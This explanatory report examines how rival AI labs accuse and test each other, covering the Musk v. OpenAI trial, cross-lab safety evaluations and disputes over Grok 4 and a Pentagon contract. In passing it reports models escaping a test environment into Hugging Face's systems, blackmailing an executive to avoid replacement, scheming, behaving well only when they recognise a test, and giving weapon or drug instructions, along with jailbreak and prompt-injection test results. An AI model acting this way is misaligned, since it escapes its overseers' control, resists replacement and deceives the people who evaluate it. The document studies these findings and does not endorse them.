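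The sham test comes into play late and is expensive to use. A brand-name drug company can honestly say that its petition raised an arguable scientific point, and a generic maker has to spend years disproving it. By then, the brand-name company's profits from the delay have already covered the cost of the petition. The test is better at limiting the most blatant abuse than at making complaints accurate.

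### Why some complaints are more useful than others

| | Bid protests | Drug petitions | EU antitrust complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a rival must complain | Usually within 10 days of learning of the problem | No fixed deadline | No fixed deadline |
| Time allowed for a decision | 100 days | 150 days | No fixed limit |
| What delay does for the complainant | Often puts the contract on hold | May keep a competitor off the market | Little, because the accused company usually carries on as before |
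| Who can see the accused side's evidence | The protester's outside lawyers, under a confidentiality order | The FDA | The Commission; the complainant sees a non-confidential version of the charges |
| Success rate | 14% of decided cases, or 52% of all cases counting voluntary relief | 8% granted in 2011–2015 | No comparable figure |

The success rates of bid protests and drug petitions measure different things, but the gap between them is too wide for that to be the whole explanation. Delay alone doesn't explain it either, because bid protests also cause delay. A protest can freeze a contract for three months, and a company that holds the previous contract may keep earning money in the meantime. The important difference may be that a bidder has to complain within days or lose its chance, whereas a drug company has been able to hold an objection back until it would do the most damage.

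Access to the file also improves complaints while they are under way. A protester's lawyers can drop an argument the record contradicts and pursue one it supports, and the agency's lawyers know the other side will read the same pages. A drug company never sees most of the generic maker's application, so it has to argue about what the application might lack. It also has little reason to withdraw a weak argument, since the petition may be useful as long as it remains open.

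A higher fee discourages complaints that are worth little to the complainant, including honest ones from small companies, but hardly affects a company with $2 million a day at stake. The Raffs were much easier to deter than Microsoft. The size of the fee seems to matter less than how the cost of complaining compares with the gain from a complaint that fails. Frontier labs can afford almost any legal fee, so a body that handled complaints between them would have to keep that gain small.

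### Musk's case against OpenAI

The largest legal dispute between people who run competing frontier labs is Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. He left in February 2018, and the next year OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. In 2023 he started xAI. He sued OpenAI in a California state court in early 2024, dropped that case, and filed a broader one in federal court that August. The federal case grew to 26 claims, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Judge's ruling gives Musk green light to press forward*.

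Musk's central claim was that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had taken donations for a charity and turned it into a business that made insiders rich. OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain purely a nonprofit, that Musk had known its plans, and that he was suing because he had failed to gain control of it. OpenAI countersued in April 2025. That August, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers allowed it to pursue claims that Musk had tried to harm it through press statements, social media posts, legal claims and a "sham bid" for its assets, according to The Star's *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court* (2025).

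Musk's own lawsuit would have been hard to call a sham under the test for antitrust cases, which requires that no reasonable person could expect the suit to win. In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers found the evidence unclear but let the accusation that OpenAI had broken a promise to operate as a charitable trust go to trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

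Musk dropped his fraud claims days before the jury trial, as Mekelburg and Burnson (2026) reported in *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*. His two main remaining claims were that OpenAI and its leaders had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early backer, was also a defendant. Musk sought $134 billion in damages, according to *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026). He said the money should go to OpenAI's charitable arm, and asked the court to remove Altman from the board and reverse OpenAI's change to a for-profit structure.

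The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Judge Gonzalez Rogers had split the case so that the jury would consider only liability, and its verdict would be advisory. On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

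Laws that set a deadline for suing exist partly because memories fade and documents disappear, but they also allow a court to end a case without deciding who was right. In Musk's suit against OpenAI, The Decoder (2026) noted that the jurors' form covered only the time limit, so they never ruled on the accusations themselves. Musk presented this as a near-vindication, writing that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. But the verdict neither confirms his account nor clears OpenAI, so his accusations should count as unresolved, despite his three weeks of evidence.

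### What the trial revealed about safety

Musk had presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission, but Gonzalez Rogers didn't want the jury to decide that issue. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told the lawyers, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. So most of the evidence concerned promises, money and control, and safety came up where it was relevant to those.

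The most direct safety testimony came from Rosie Campbell, who had worked at OpenAI on preparing for much more capable AI. According to a press report reposted by Sarkariforms, she said that OpenAI had eliminated both of its long-term safety teams, and that about half of her own team had left instead of taking another job there. The press had covered the closing of both teams in 2024. Her estimate adds to that coverage by suggesting that OpenAI lost much of her team's expertise, which it could have moved elsewhere in the company.

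Campbell also explained that she signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return, after the board fired him in November 2023, because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft. She expected Microsoft to care even less about safety. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed the letter, and outsiders took it as a vote of confidence in Altman. We can't infer from one person's reasons why hundreds of others signed, but her reasons show that the letter was weaker evidence of trust than it looked.

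Her testimony was awkward for Musk too, because she thought xAI's approach to safety was probably worse than OpenAI's, though this was an informed opinion without inside knowledge of xAI. Musk's own answers may have been more damaging. When OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked what he knew of OpenAI's safety procedures, Musk answered that a company seeking profit couldn't be safe. xAI also seeks profit, so the same objection would apply to it. Asked about OpenAI's "safety card", an informal name for a system card, he replied, "Why would it be a card?" xAI publishes its own version of the document, as noted in Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

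The phrase is unusual, so Musk may not have recognised it. Even so, we might expect the head of a lab who accuses a competitor of neglecting safety to know how that competitor reports its safety tests. Savitt also suggested that xAI had trained Grok on racist and sexist material. Musk replied that reading such things doesn't make a person racist or sexist, which left open what xAI had used. Savitt also confronted him about calling OpenAI's safety team "jackasses", according to *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial*.

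The public did not learn from any of this whether a current model was dangerous or whether either lab had skipped a particular test. The part of the trial most relevant to the quality of present-day safety work was an exchange about what to call a publicly available document.

### What it revealed about governance

The evidence about how OpenAI was run was much more detailed. Two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified about why the board had fired Altman. McCauley said he hadn't been open enough for OpenAI's unusual structure to work, in which a nonprofit board was supposed to control the business and put its mission ahead of profit. According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, she testified that Altman had lied to another director by saying McCauley wanted to remove Toner, and that he hadn't told the board before OpenAI released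 ChatGPT.

Toner had already told a podcast in 2024 that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and journalists had reported much of the rest. The lawsuit turned these accounts into sworn testimony that the other side could test. It also revealed new details. In a deposition in October 2025, OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, described a 52-page memo he had written for the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He conceded that much of his material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that he hadn't checked some of it with the people involved. A leaked copy of the memo would have damaged Altman, but readers might never have learned how much of it was second-hand.

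Discovery also brought out Brockman's diary. In 2017 he wrote that it would be "a lie" to say OpenAI's leaders were committed to the nonprofit if they turned it into a company three months later. OpenAI said Musk's lawyers had quoted his private reflections out of context. The entry is still good evidence that at least one founder saw a conflict between what the leaders were telling Musk and what they might do, although it doesn't prove they had made him a binding promise.

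At the trial, some insiders disclosed how much their stakes in OpenAI were worth. Brockman said his was worth about $30 billion. Joshua Achiam, a longtime OpenAI researcher who testified for the company, said his was worth more than $10 million, according to The American Bazaar (2026). These figures help readers judge the testimony of people who would gain from OpenAI's success, just as Musk's ownership of a competitor helps them judge his, but they don't show that Brockman or Achiam acted wrongly.

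Musk's record on governance also suffered. Altman testified that Musk had pushed for a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla, and had wanted control to pass to his children after his death, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). OpenAI had published emails in 2024 about the proposed stake and merger. If Altman's account is right, Musk had objected less to a for-profit OpenAI than to not running it. That bears on his motive, but OpenAI could have broken its promises to its donors regardless of what he wanted.

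This part of the evidence matters for safety because OpenAI had said publicly that its nonprofit board would keep commercial pressure in check, and former board members testified under oath that the chief executive had not informed them about an important launch. But the events were several years old, and most of the people who testified about the old board had left. The evidence is therefore more useful for judging whether to trust such structures in general than for judging how OpenAI's board worked in 2026.

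### Personal matters and their cost

Much of what came out was merely embarrassing. Text messages between Altman and a former OpenAI executive became memes and inspired parody songs, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Musk testified that he never loses his temper and then raised his voice at Savitt. His lawyers tried and failed to keep his ties to President Trump out of the record.

Some of this had a legitimate use, because both sides had made honesty the main issue. Musk's lawyer told jurors that OpenAI couldn't win if they didn't believe Altman, and OpenAI's lawyer called Musk a witness "whom no document and no other witness corroborates" (Bloomberg Government, *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*). Still, an overseer learns very little about a lab's safety tests from a witness's temper. Much of the coverage was about material like this, so someone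 who followed the trial through headlines could easily have missed Campbell.

The case also didn't directly produce a correction. In May 2025, while the case was under way, OpenAI abandoned a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. OpenAI credited discussions with civic leaders and with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. Musk's lawsuit may have added to the pressure, but the attorneys general had the legal power to object to the plan without him.

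### The appeal and the other lawsuits

Musk announced an appeal on the day of the verdict, and by late May his lawyers were preparing it, according to Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*. If the appeals court agreed that he had sued in time, it would probably send the case back for more proceedings instead of deciding whether OpenAI had betrayed a charity. In July 2026 he also won an order that could lead the court to consider his separate antitrust claims about OpenAI's alliance with Microsoft, though Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, noted the judge's scepticism.

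xAI's own suits have brought out less. It accused OpenAI of poaching its engineers to steal trade secrets, but in June 2026 another federal judge dismissed the case for the second time. She ruled that xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI had encouraged a former xAI engineer, Xuechen Li, to take any, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). OpenAI then asked the court to make xAI pay $1 million of its legal fees, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*. US trade secret law allows this when a company brings a claim in bad faith.

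xAI appealed in August and argued that the judge had set an "impossibly high" bar, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026). Its complaint illustrates a real difficulty. A company that suspects a rival of hidden misconduct often needs discovery to prove it, but a court won't order discovery for long unless the company can already point to facts that make the misconduct plausible. A low bar would let labs search each other's files on a hunch, and a high one protects a lab that has hidden its conduct well.

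A settlement can keep evidence from coming out later in a case. xAI and X Corp., Musk's social media company, had also sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas over Apple's decision to build ChatGPT into the iPhone. xAI, by then renamed SpaceXAI, settled with Apple but kept its claims against OpenAI, and OpenAI had to file an emergency motion to learn the terms, according to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*.

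## What changes when rivals test each other's products?

A lab can test a rival's chatbot without a court order and publish the test along with the result, so anyone who doubts the result can run the test again. This makes the tester's motives matter less than they would for a bare accusation, although they can still affect which tests it runs and which results it publishes. Software companies have tested each other's products this way for more than a decade and have left much better records than the AI labs have.

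### Google's search for other companies' flaws

Project Zero, a team of security researchers that Google set up in 2014, looks for exploitable flaws in widely used software, including products from Google's competitors Apple and Microsoft. Google has a legitimate reason to do this, because people use its services on iPhones and Windows computers, and a flaw in those devices can put those users at risk. Google may also gain when a competitor's product looks insecure.

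The team follows a published policy:

1. It reports the flaw privately to the company, which starts a 90-day clock.
2. About a week later, it publishes the names of the company and the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but nothing that would help an attacker. It began doing this as a trial in July 2025.
3. If the company releases a fix within the 90 days, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users have time to install the fix.
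4. If there is no fix by day 90, the team publishes the details immediately. A company that expects to finish within another 14 days can ask for an extension.
5. If attackers are already using the flaw, the company gets seven days instead of 90, with a possible three-day extension.

Google can choose which products to examine, but once it has reported a flaw, it can't withhold the details until a rival is about to launch a product. Drug companies, by contrast, could time their petitions against generics to a rival's launch.

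In February 2022, Ryan Schoen of Project Zero published figures on how companies had responded to the team's reports. Between 2019 and 2021, the team reported 376 flaws under the 90-day deadline. Companies had fixed 351 of them (93%) and declined to fix 14, and 11 were still open. The average time to a fix was 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. Over the whole period, Microsoft took 83 days on average, Apple 69 and Google 44. Sixty of the flaws were in Google's own products, and outsiders who doubt Google's faster average can check the dates in the team's public records.

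The fixes are strong evidence that the reports were right, since a company wouldn't normally rewrite its software to remove a flaw that didn't exist. They are weaker evidence that the deadline made companies release fixes faster, because companies may have been speeding up their updates anyway. Project Zero's reports are much easier to confirm than short sellers' fraud allegations, because they usually come with code that triggers the flaw, so the accused company's engineers can check it themselves.

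Microsoft has objected to the rigid timing. On 13 October 2014, Project Zero reported a flaw in Windows 8.1 that let an ordinary user gain administrator powers. Microsoft asked Google to wait until 13 January 2015, when it planned to release the fix in its regular monthly update. Google published on 11 January, when the 90 days ran out. Chris Betz, a senior director in Microsoft's security team, wrote that the decision felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'".

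Waiting two more days would have done Google little harm and spared Windows users some risk. But if Google had made an exception for Microsoft, other companies would have asked for one too. The next month Google added the 14-day extension, which would have covered this case. Microsoft's researchers have also tested Google's products. In 2017 they found a flaw in Chrome and complained that Google had made the code for the fix public before users received the update.

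AI faults are harder to handle this way. A software flaw is usually either present or absent, and a good patch removes it. A chatbot might give a dangerous answer once in 200 attempts, and retraining might reduce that to once in 2,000. The two companies would then have to agree on what rate is acceptable, and possibly on whether the answer was dangerous at all.

### Private inspections of nuclear plants

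US nuclear operators inspect each other too, but they keep the results to themselves. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Every operator of a US commercial nuclear plant belongs to it. About every two years, the institute sends each plant a team that includes staff on loan from other operators. The team watches the crews work and interviews them, and the institute then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. Chief executives hear the grades at a private meeting, and the industry's mutual insurer considers them when setting premiums.

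The operators accept this because an accident at one plant hurts them all, a dependence Joseph Rees described in his 1994 book about the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*. After Three Mile Island, the federal regulator stopped issuing licences for a time and ordered expensive changes at plants across the country. Federal law also requires every operator to contribute up to roughly $160 million for each reactor it runs if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance.

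Because the inspectors keep their findings secret, a manager can show them embarrassing records without expecting to read about them in the newspaper. The inspectors therefore see the kind of internal conduct that rival AI labs can only guess at. But people who live near a plant can't learn its grade. A campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, tried to get the institute's reports from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had received copies. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the Commission keep them secret, reasoning that companies might otherwise stop volunteering such information.

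Private pressure can also fail for years. The institute repeatedly warned the Philadelphia Electric Company about its Peach Bottom plant, with little effect. In 1987 the Commission shut the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. A scathing letter from the institute's president then helped force out the company's top executives. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a deep hole in the reactor's lid. Neither the institute's inspectors nor the Commission's had noticed it.

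AI labs only partly share the consequences of each other's accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some legislators responded by calling for more regulation of AI models in general, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. Rivals therefore share the political consequences of an accident, but they don't share the legal bill and may pick up the customers who leave. Most nuclear operators in 1979 were regional monopolies, so they weren't tempted to win customers from an operator that had an accident.

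### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in each other's models

According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests*, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's models in June and early July 2025 and published the results simultaneously on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The Claude models could work with or without this step.

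OpenAI (2025) wrote that both labs tested publicly released models, though some later press accounts describe them as unreleased. It also wrote that it reached Claude through a public API, the interface software developers use. The access was unusual because each lab relaxed some of the safeguards outside the model, such as filters that block harmful requests, which would have interfered with the tests. The results therefore describe models with less protection than ordinary users would have encountered.

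OpenAI ran four groups of tests and compared Claude with its own models:

| What OpenAI tested | How | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Putting the developer's instructions before the user's | Users try to extract a secret password or talk the model out of its rules | Both Claude models and o3 scored a perfect 1.000 on the password test; Claude slightly beat o3 at keeping to its rules |
| Resisting jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting banned content | 60 banned questions, each in about 20 disguises | Claude scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, mostly because of grading errors |
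| Avoiding made-up facts | Questions about people and obscure facts, with no web access | Claude refused up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini got more right and more wrong |
| Scheming, such as lying about a task or sabotaging it | 13 staged tasks, each run 100 times | o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least overall; o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning did worse |

The average rate of scheming was below 25% for every model, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*

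Anthropic looked at sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users too readily), whistleblowing, self-preservation, cooperation with misuse and the ability to sabotage work undetected. It reported most of its main findings as comparisons rather than percentages. It concluded that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better overall, and that every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree. In its most worrying results, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated with misuse more readily than o3 did and gave detailed instructions for making drugs, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

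Both labs warned against treating the results as a ranking. OpenAI noted that each lab knew its own models much better than the other's and had different access to them. It also said that its tests were deliberately extreme and didn't show how often a model would misbehave in ordinary use. Anthropic gave similar warnings about its simulations.

Each lab published findings that favoured its competitor. Anthropic praised o3, and OpenAI reported that Claude led at following developers' instructions. Publishing these findings went against each lab's own interest, but a lab that agrees to a joint test has a reason to be polite. We can't infer much from the reports about what either lab would have published if it had found something disastrous.

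The exercise also confirmed problems better than it discovered or corrected them. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings generally matched its existing research priorities. It pointed to improvements in GPT-5, which it had launched in early August, before either report came out. Anthropic's tests may have influenced that work, but OpenAI didn't credit them with any particular change.

### How a lab's own test can favour its own model

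OpenAI was frank about how its methods had affected the results, and its examples show how a less careful lab could have published a misleading ranking. In the jailbreak test, the AI program that marked the answers often misjudged a model that steered the user towards something harmless instead of flatly refusing, which Claude did more often. OpenAI's researchers read the answers themselves and concluded that these errors accounted for most of Claude's apparent deficit against OpenAI's models.

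The tester's choice of settings also affects the results. OpenAI asked the models to act as maths tutors who guide students without giving away the answer, then tried to persuade them to reveal it. Sonnet 4 without reasoning beat Opus 4 with reasoning by a wide margin, so a lab could make Claude look strong or weak by choosing which version to test. OpenAI's models also accept a separate "developer message" that carries more authority than the user's. Using it raised GPT-4.1's score above 0.75 and o3's above 0.98, but OpenAI left it out of the main comparison because Claude has no equivalent. OpenAI could have argued instead that the higher scores were the realistic ones because customers can use the developer message.

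The way a lab counts answers can decide which model wins. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models face 100 factual questions. The first refuses 70 and gets 15 of the other 30 right. The second refuses 4 and gets 48 of the other 96 right. Both are right on half the questions they answer, but the first model's lab could report fewer errors (15 against 48), and the second's could report more correct answers (48 against 15). OpenAI's results on one test followed roughly this pattern, and the company reported both the errors and the refusals.

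A lab's own test can be harder on its own models than on a rival's. OpenAI's staff found many of the trick conversations by attacking OpenAI's models, then replayed the same words to Claude. They also designed nearly all the scheming tasks around weaknesses in OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. Claude could have had different weaknesses that these tests didn't cover. But if a lab has trained its newest model to pass its own tests, those tests will be easier for that model than for a rival's.

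Labs also publish comparisons without the rival's involvement. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 compares how often attackers could hijack models by hiding instructions in material the models read. With one attempt, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 12.5% of the time against Google's Gemini 3 Pro. With 100 attempts, the rates were 63% and 92%. Claude did better both times, but a reader who saw only the one-attempt rates would think it much safer than a reader who saw only the 100-attempt rates. In this case, an outside company, Gray Swan, built the test, and Anthropic published both sets of rates.

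Labs sometimes test models more to make a point than to evaluate a product. In June 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies in a staged scenario where they could avoid replacement by blackmailing an executive. Its own Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80%, so Anthropic hadn't arranged the test to flatter itself. But a member of its alignment team later said the purpose was to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people", according to an interview extract posted by Willison (2026). Anthropic may still have been right about the risk, but the remark is a reason to ask how many less dramatic scenarios it tried.

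Anthropic later tested many more of its competitors' models than it had in the exercise with OpenAI. In the summer of 2026, it ran simulations on at least 14 models, eight of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Anthropic (2026) said the results came from "actively" looking for serious misbehaviour under controlled conditions, so they show what the models can do but not how often they do it.

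Publishing the code answers some of these objections. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool in which AI agents create test situations for other models. The company reported that its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall risk of 14 models, narrowly ahead of GPT-5. A sceptic could rerun the tests with new scenarios, or have another company's model mark the answers. If Claude's lead disappeared, readers would know that the result had depended on Anthropic's choices.

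Open test code helps only if someone reruns the tests before the lab changes or retires the model. Labs can also train their models on published tests, and a model may behave well just because it recognises a test. OpenAI found that both Opus 4 and o3 sometimes concluded that they were being evaluated, which made their good behaviour harder to interpret. Independent researchers can deal with some of this by keeping a few scenarios secret until they have tested every model.

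### Who is allowed to test?

The major labs' terms of service forbid customers from using their models to build competing ones. One of the labs' main worries is distillation, in which a company trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. A company testing a model may send very similar questions to one copying it, so a lab can't always use its records to tell which is which.

On 1 August 2025, after the two labs had finished their tests but before they published the results, WIRED reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic alleged that OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms by using Claude while building new GPT models, as Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* also noted. Anthropic said OpenAI could still use the API for benchmarking and safety evaluations, which it called standard practice in the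 industry. OpenAI also called such testing standard, but said the decision was disappointing because Anthropic still had access to OpenAI's API.

The exception kept testing possible, but on Anthropic's terms. A lab that grants access as a favour can decide what counts as a safety evaluation. Rivals and academics have no legal right to test the lab's models, so they may judge the lab less harshly to keep their access. Google's researchers don't have this problem when they look for flaws in Windows, because they can buy a copy and examine it on their own computers.

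A contract could make access more secure, and OpenAI and Anthropic came close to signing one in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. The agreement would have been legally binding and given each lab API access to the other's commercial models, but not its unreleased ones, according to a summary by a Chinese financial news site (华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*). Both labs promised not to keep data from the tests, presumably to ease fears of distillation.

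*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the labs abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. The article is written for investors and relies on another outlet's summary. The labs don't appear to have published a second joint exercise. Ehsan suggests that lawyers may worry about written warnings. If a lab releases a model after a competitor has documented a danger, anyone the model harms can use that document in court. This is a guess about why the talks failed, but the legal risk does give labs a reason to avoid such warnings. The same risk would make a competitor's warning hard to ignore.

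Elon Musk wants rivals to go further and test models before release. In July 2026 he proposed giving competitors a week or two of early access so they could "keep each other honest". The government would step in only if a company ignored a problem a rival had raised. *Elon Musk's AI Safety Plan* (Abdullahi, 2026) described a similar proposal he made in September as an independent checkpoint. Sharing models before release would be a large change. The Frontier Model Forum, through which several leading companies share information about threats, doesn't have its members share unreleased models, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported, and xAI isn't a member.

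Early access would let rivals find faults before release, but it would also give them the same incentive as the drug companies to delay a competitor with weak objections. The access could also come too late. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test, so a review in the last fortnight before release would not protect against that kind of accident.

In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working on safety measures with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies also want to launch a safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish because they fear the findings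 could reveal trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). If the new body keeps its findings private too, it will resemble the nuclear institute, but without a regulator like the one that shut down Peach Bottom.

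## Have AI labs' public accusations against each other held up?

Researchers have measured how often short sellers' allegations prove correct, and the National Advertising Division and GAO publish their own results every year. Nobody appears to have compiled a similar record for AI labs. The available evidence is a handful of accusations that reached the press. Later filings, tests and disclosures help to check some of them.

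### Grok 4 and the missing system card

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, a day after an earlier version of the chatbot had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". It published no system card. Within about a week, two safety researchers at rival labs had complained on their personal accounts, as Al-Sibai reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*.

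Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote that he had hesitated to post because he worked for a competitor. He called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible", said that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons and suicide methods, and thought it unclear whether xAI had done any safety training. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch "reckless". He said that other labs at least did some safety assessment before a release and documented what they found, and that xAI did not.

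Anyone could see on xAI's website that the card was missing, and xAI had released earlier versions of Grok without one, so the researchers mainly explained to a wider audience why the omission mattered. xAI also seemed to be breaking a promise. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it had committed to disclosing its models' capabilities and being open about its risk assessments, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*.

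Marks's suggestion that xAI had done no testing is more doubtful, and he had no obvious way of knowing. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, called it "false" that the company had run no tests for dangerous capabilities. He gave no results, and xAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about whether a card existed. Barak had been more careful, saying only that outsiders couldn't tell.

On 20 August, about five weeks after the complaints, xAI published a model card for Grok 4 and a safety framework. The card reported tests of the model's knowledge of biology and chemistry and its skill at cyber attacks. This supports Hendrycks, but results published in August don't prove that xAI had finished testing before the July launch.

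The new documents were weak, and AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* examined them in detail. To guard against losing control of a model, xAI required it to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test that puts models under pressure to say things they don't believe. A model that behaved well only because it recognised the test would also pass, so the result provides little information about the most serious risks.

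xAI also claimed that its safeguards made Grok 4 refuse nearly all harmful requests. But for some days afterwards, according to AI Lab Watch, the model still gave instructions for making a nerve agent to anyone who asked directly. It later stopped. The first version of the card said that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model and found that, without safeguards, it might plausibly help a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, as other leading models might. xAI removed all mention of the institute a day or two later without announcing the change, and the reason isn't known. The card still cited "third-party testing" as evidence that Grok 4 was worse than human professionals at cyber attacks.

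The complaints may have led xAI to publish sooner, but it had other reasons to publish. It had released a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a new version within three months, so the new version was already overdue. At the end of July it said it would sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which asks companies for a framework and a report on each major model. The Hitler episode had also brought it far more bad publicity than two researchers' posts could.

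xAI kept publishing model cards after the scandal. It released one for Grok 4.1 in November 2025 and was still releasing them in the spring of 2026, though it is harder to establish whether every model since then has had one. The quality of its safety work didn't improve to match. xAI failed the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index and was one of four companies that didn't return the institute's survey, according to Axios.

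The critics' own employers had a mixed record. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model, and had published the card for its "deep research" tool about three weeks after launch. Marks acknowledged that OpenAI and Google "have issues" of this kind. Anthropic usually published its cards on launch day, so he had a better basis for criticizing xAI than Barak did, although the institute's panel faulted Anthropic that year for leaving out a human uplift trial. This record suggests that xAI and OpenAI differed less than a reader of Barak's post might have thought, though it doesn't make the complaint about Grok 4 less accurate.

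### OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human control. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. On 27 February the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that threatened its business with military contractors. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon the same day and said it had secured similar limits.

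Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded in an all-staff message that leaked on 4 March. He called OpenAI's account "mendacious" and "safety theater", and many of Sam Altman's statements "straight up lies", according to Goldman (2026), in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*.

Some of this could be checked, because OpenAI had published excerpts from the contract on 28 February. The contract allowed the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. Taken alone, that restriction only held the Pentagon to rules it already had. OpenAI replied that the Pentagon couldn't loosen the restriction later by rewriting its policy, because the contract fixed those rules as they stood.

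The wording on surveillance had a clearer gap. It ruled out "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information, but US agencies can legally buy large amounts of personal data, such as phone locations, from commercial brokers. An AI model could combine these records into a detailed picture of someone's life. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon had pressed Anthropic to drop a phrase about analysing data acquired in bulk, so he had first-hand reason to notice the gap.

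On 2 March OpenAI announced new wording that barred the intentional use of its models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data. OpenAI said intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. Altman admitted he had rushed the deal and that it had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

The amendment supports Amodei's view that the original protections were weaker than OpenAI's announcement implied. It doesn't show that Altman lied, because he may have believed that existing law already covered the problem. Amodei's memo leaked two days after the amendment, so it didn't bring about the change through public pressure. Lawyers, journalists and some OpenAI staff had publicly made the same objection over the weekend.

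Amodei's argument about technical safeguards is harder to assess. OpenAI said it would run the models only on its cloud systems, keep its own filters in place and have engineers with security clearance involved. Amodei judged such measures to be about 20% real and 80% theatre. He argued that a model sorting through records can't determine whether they belong to Americans or how the agency got them, and that a model picking out a vehicle in an image can't determine whether a person will review the choice before anyone fires. OpenAI could answer that its engineers might know this context. The public can't learn who is right while the work is classified and the full contract is unpublished.

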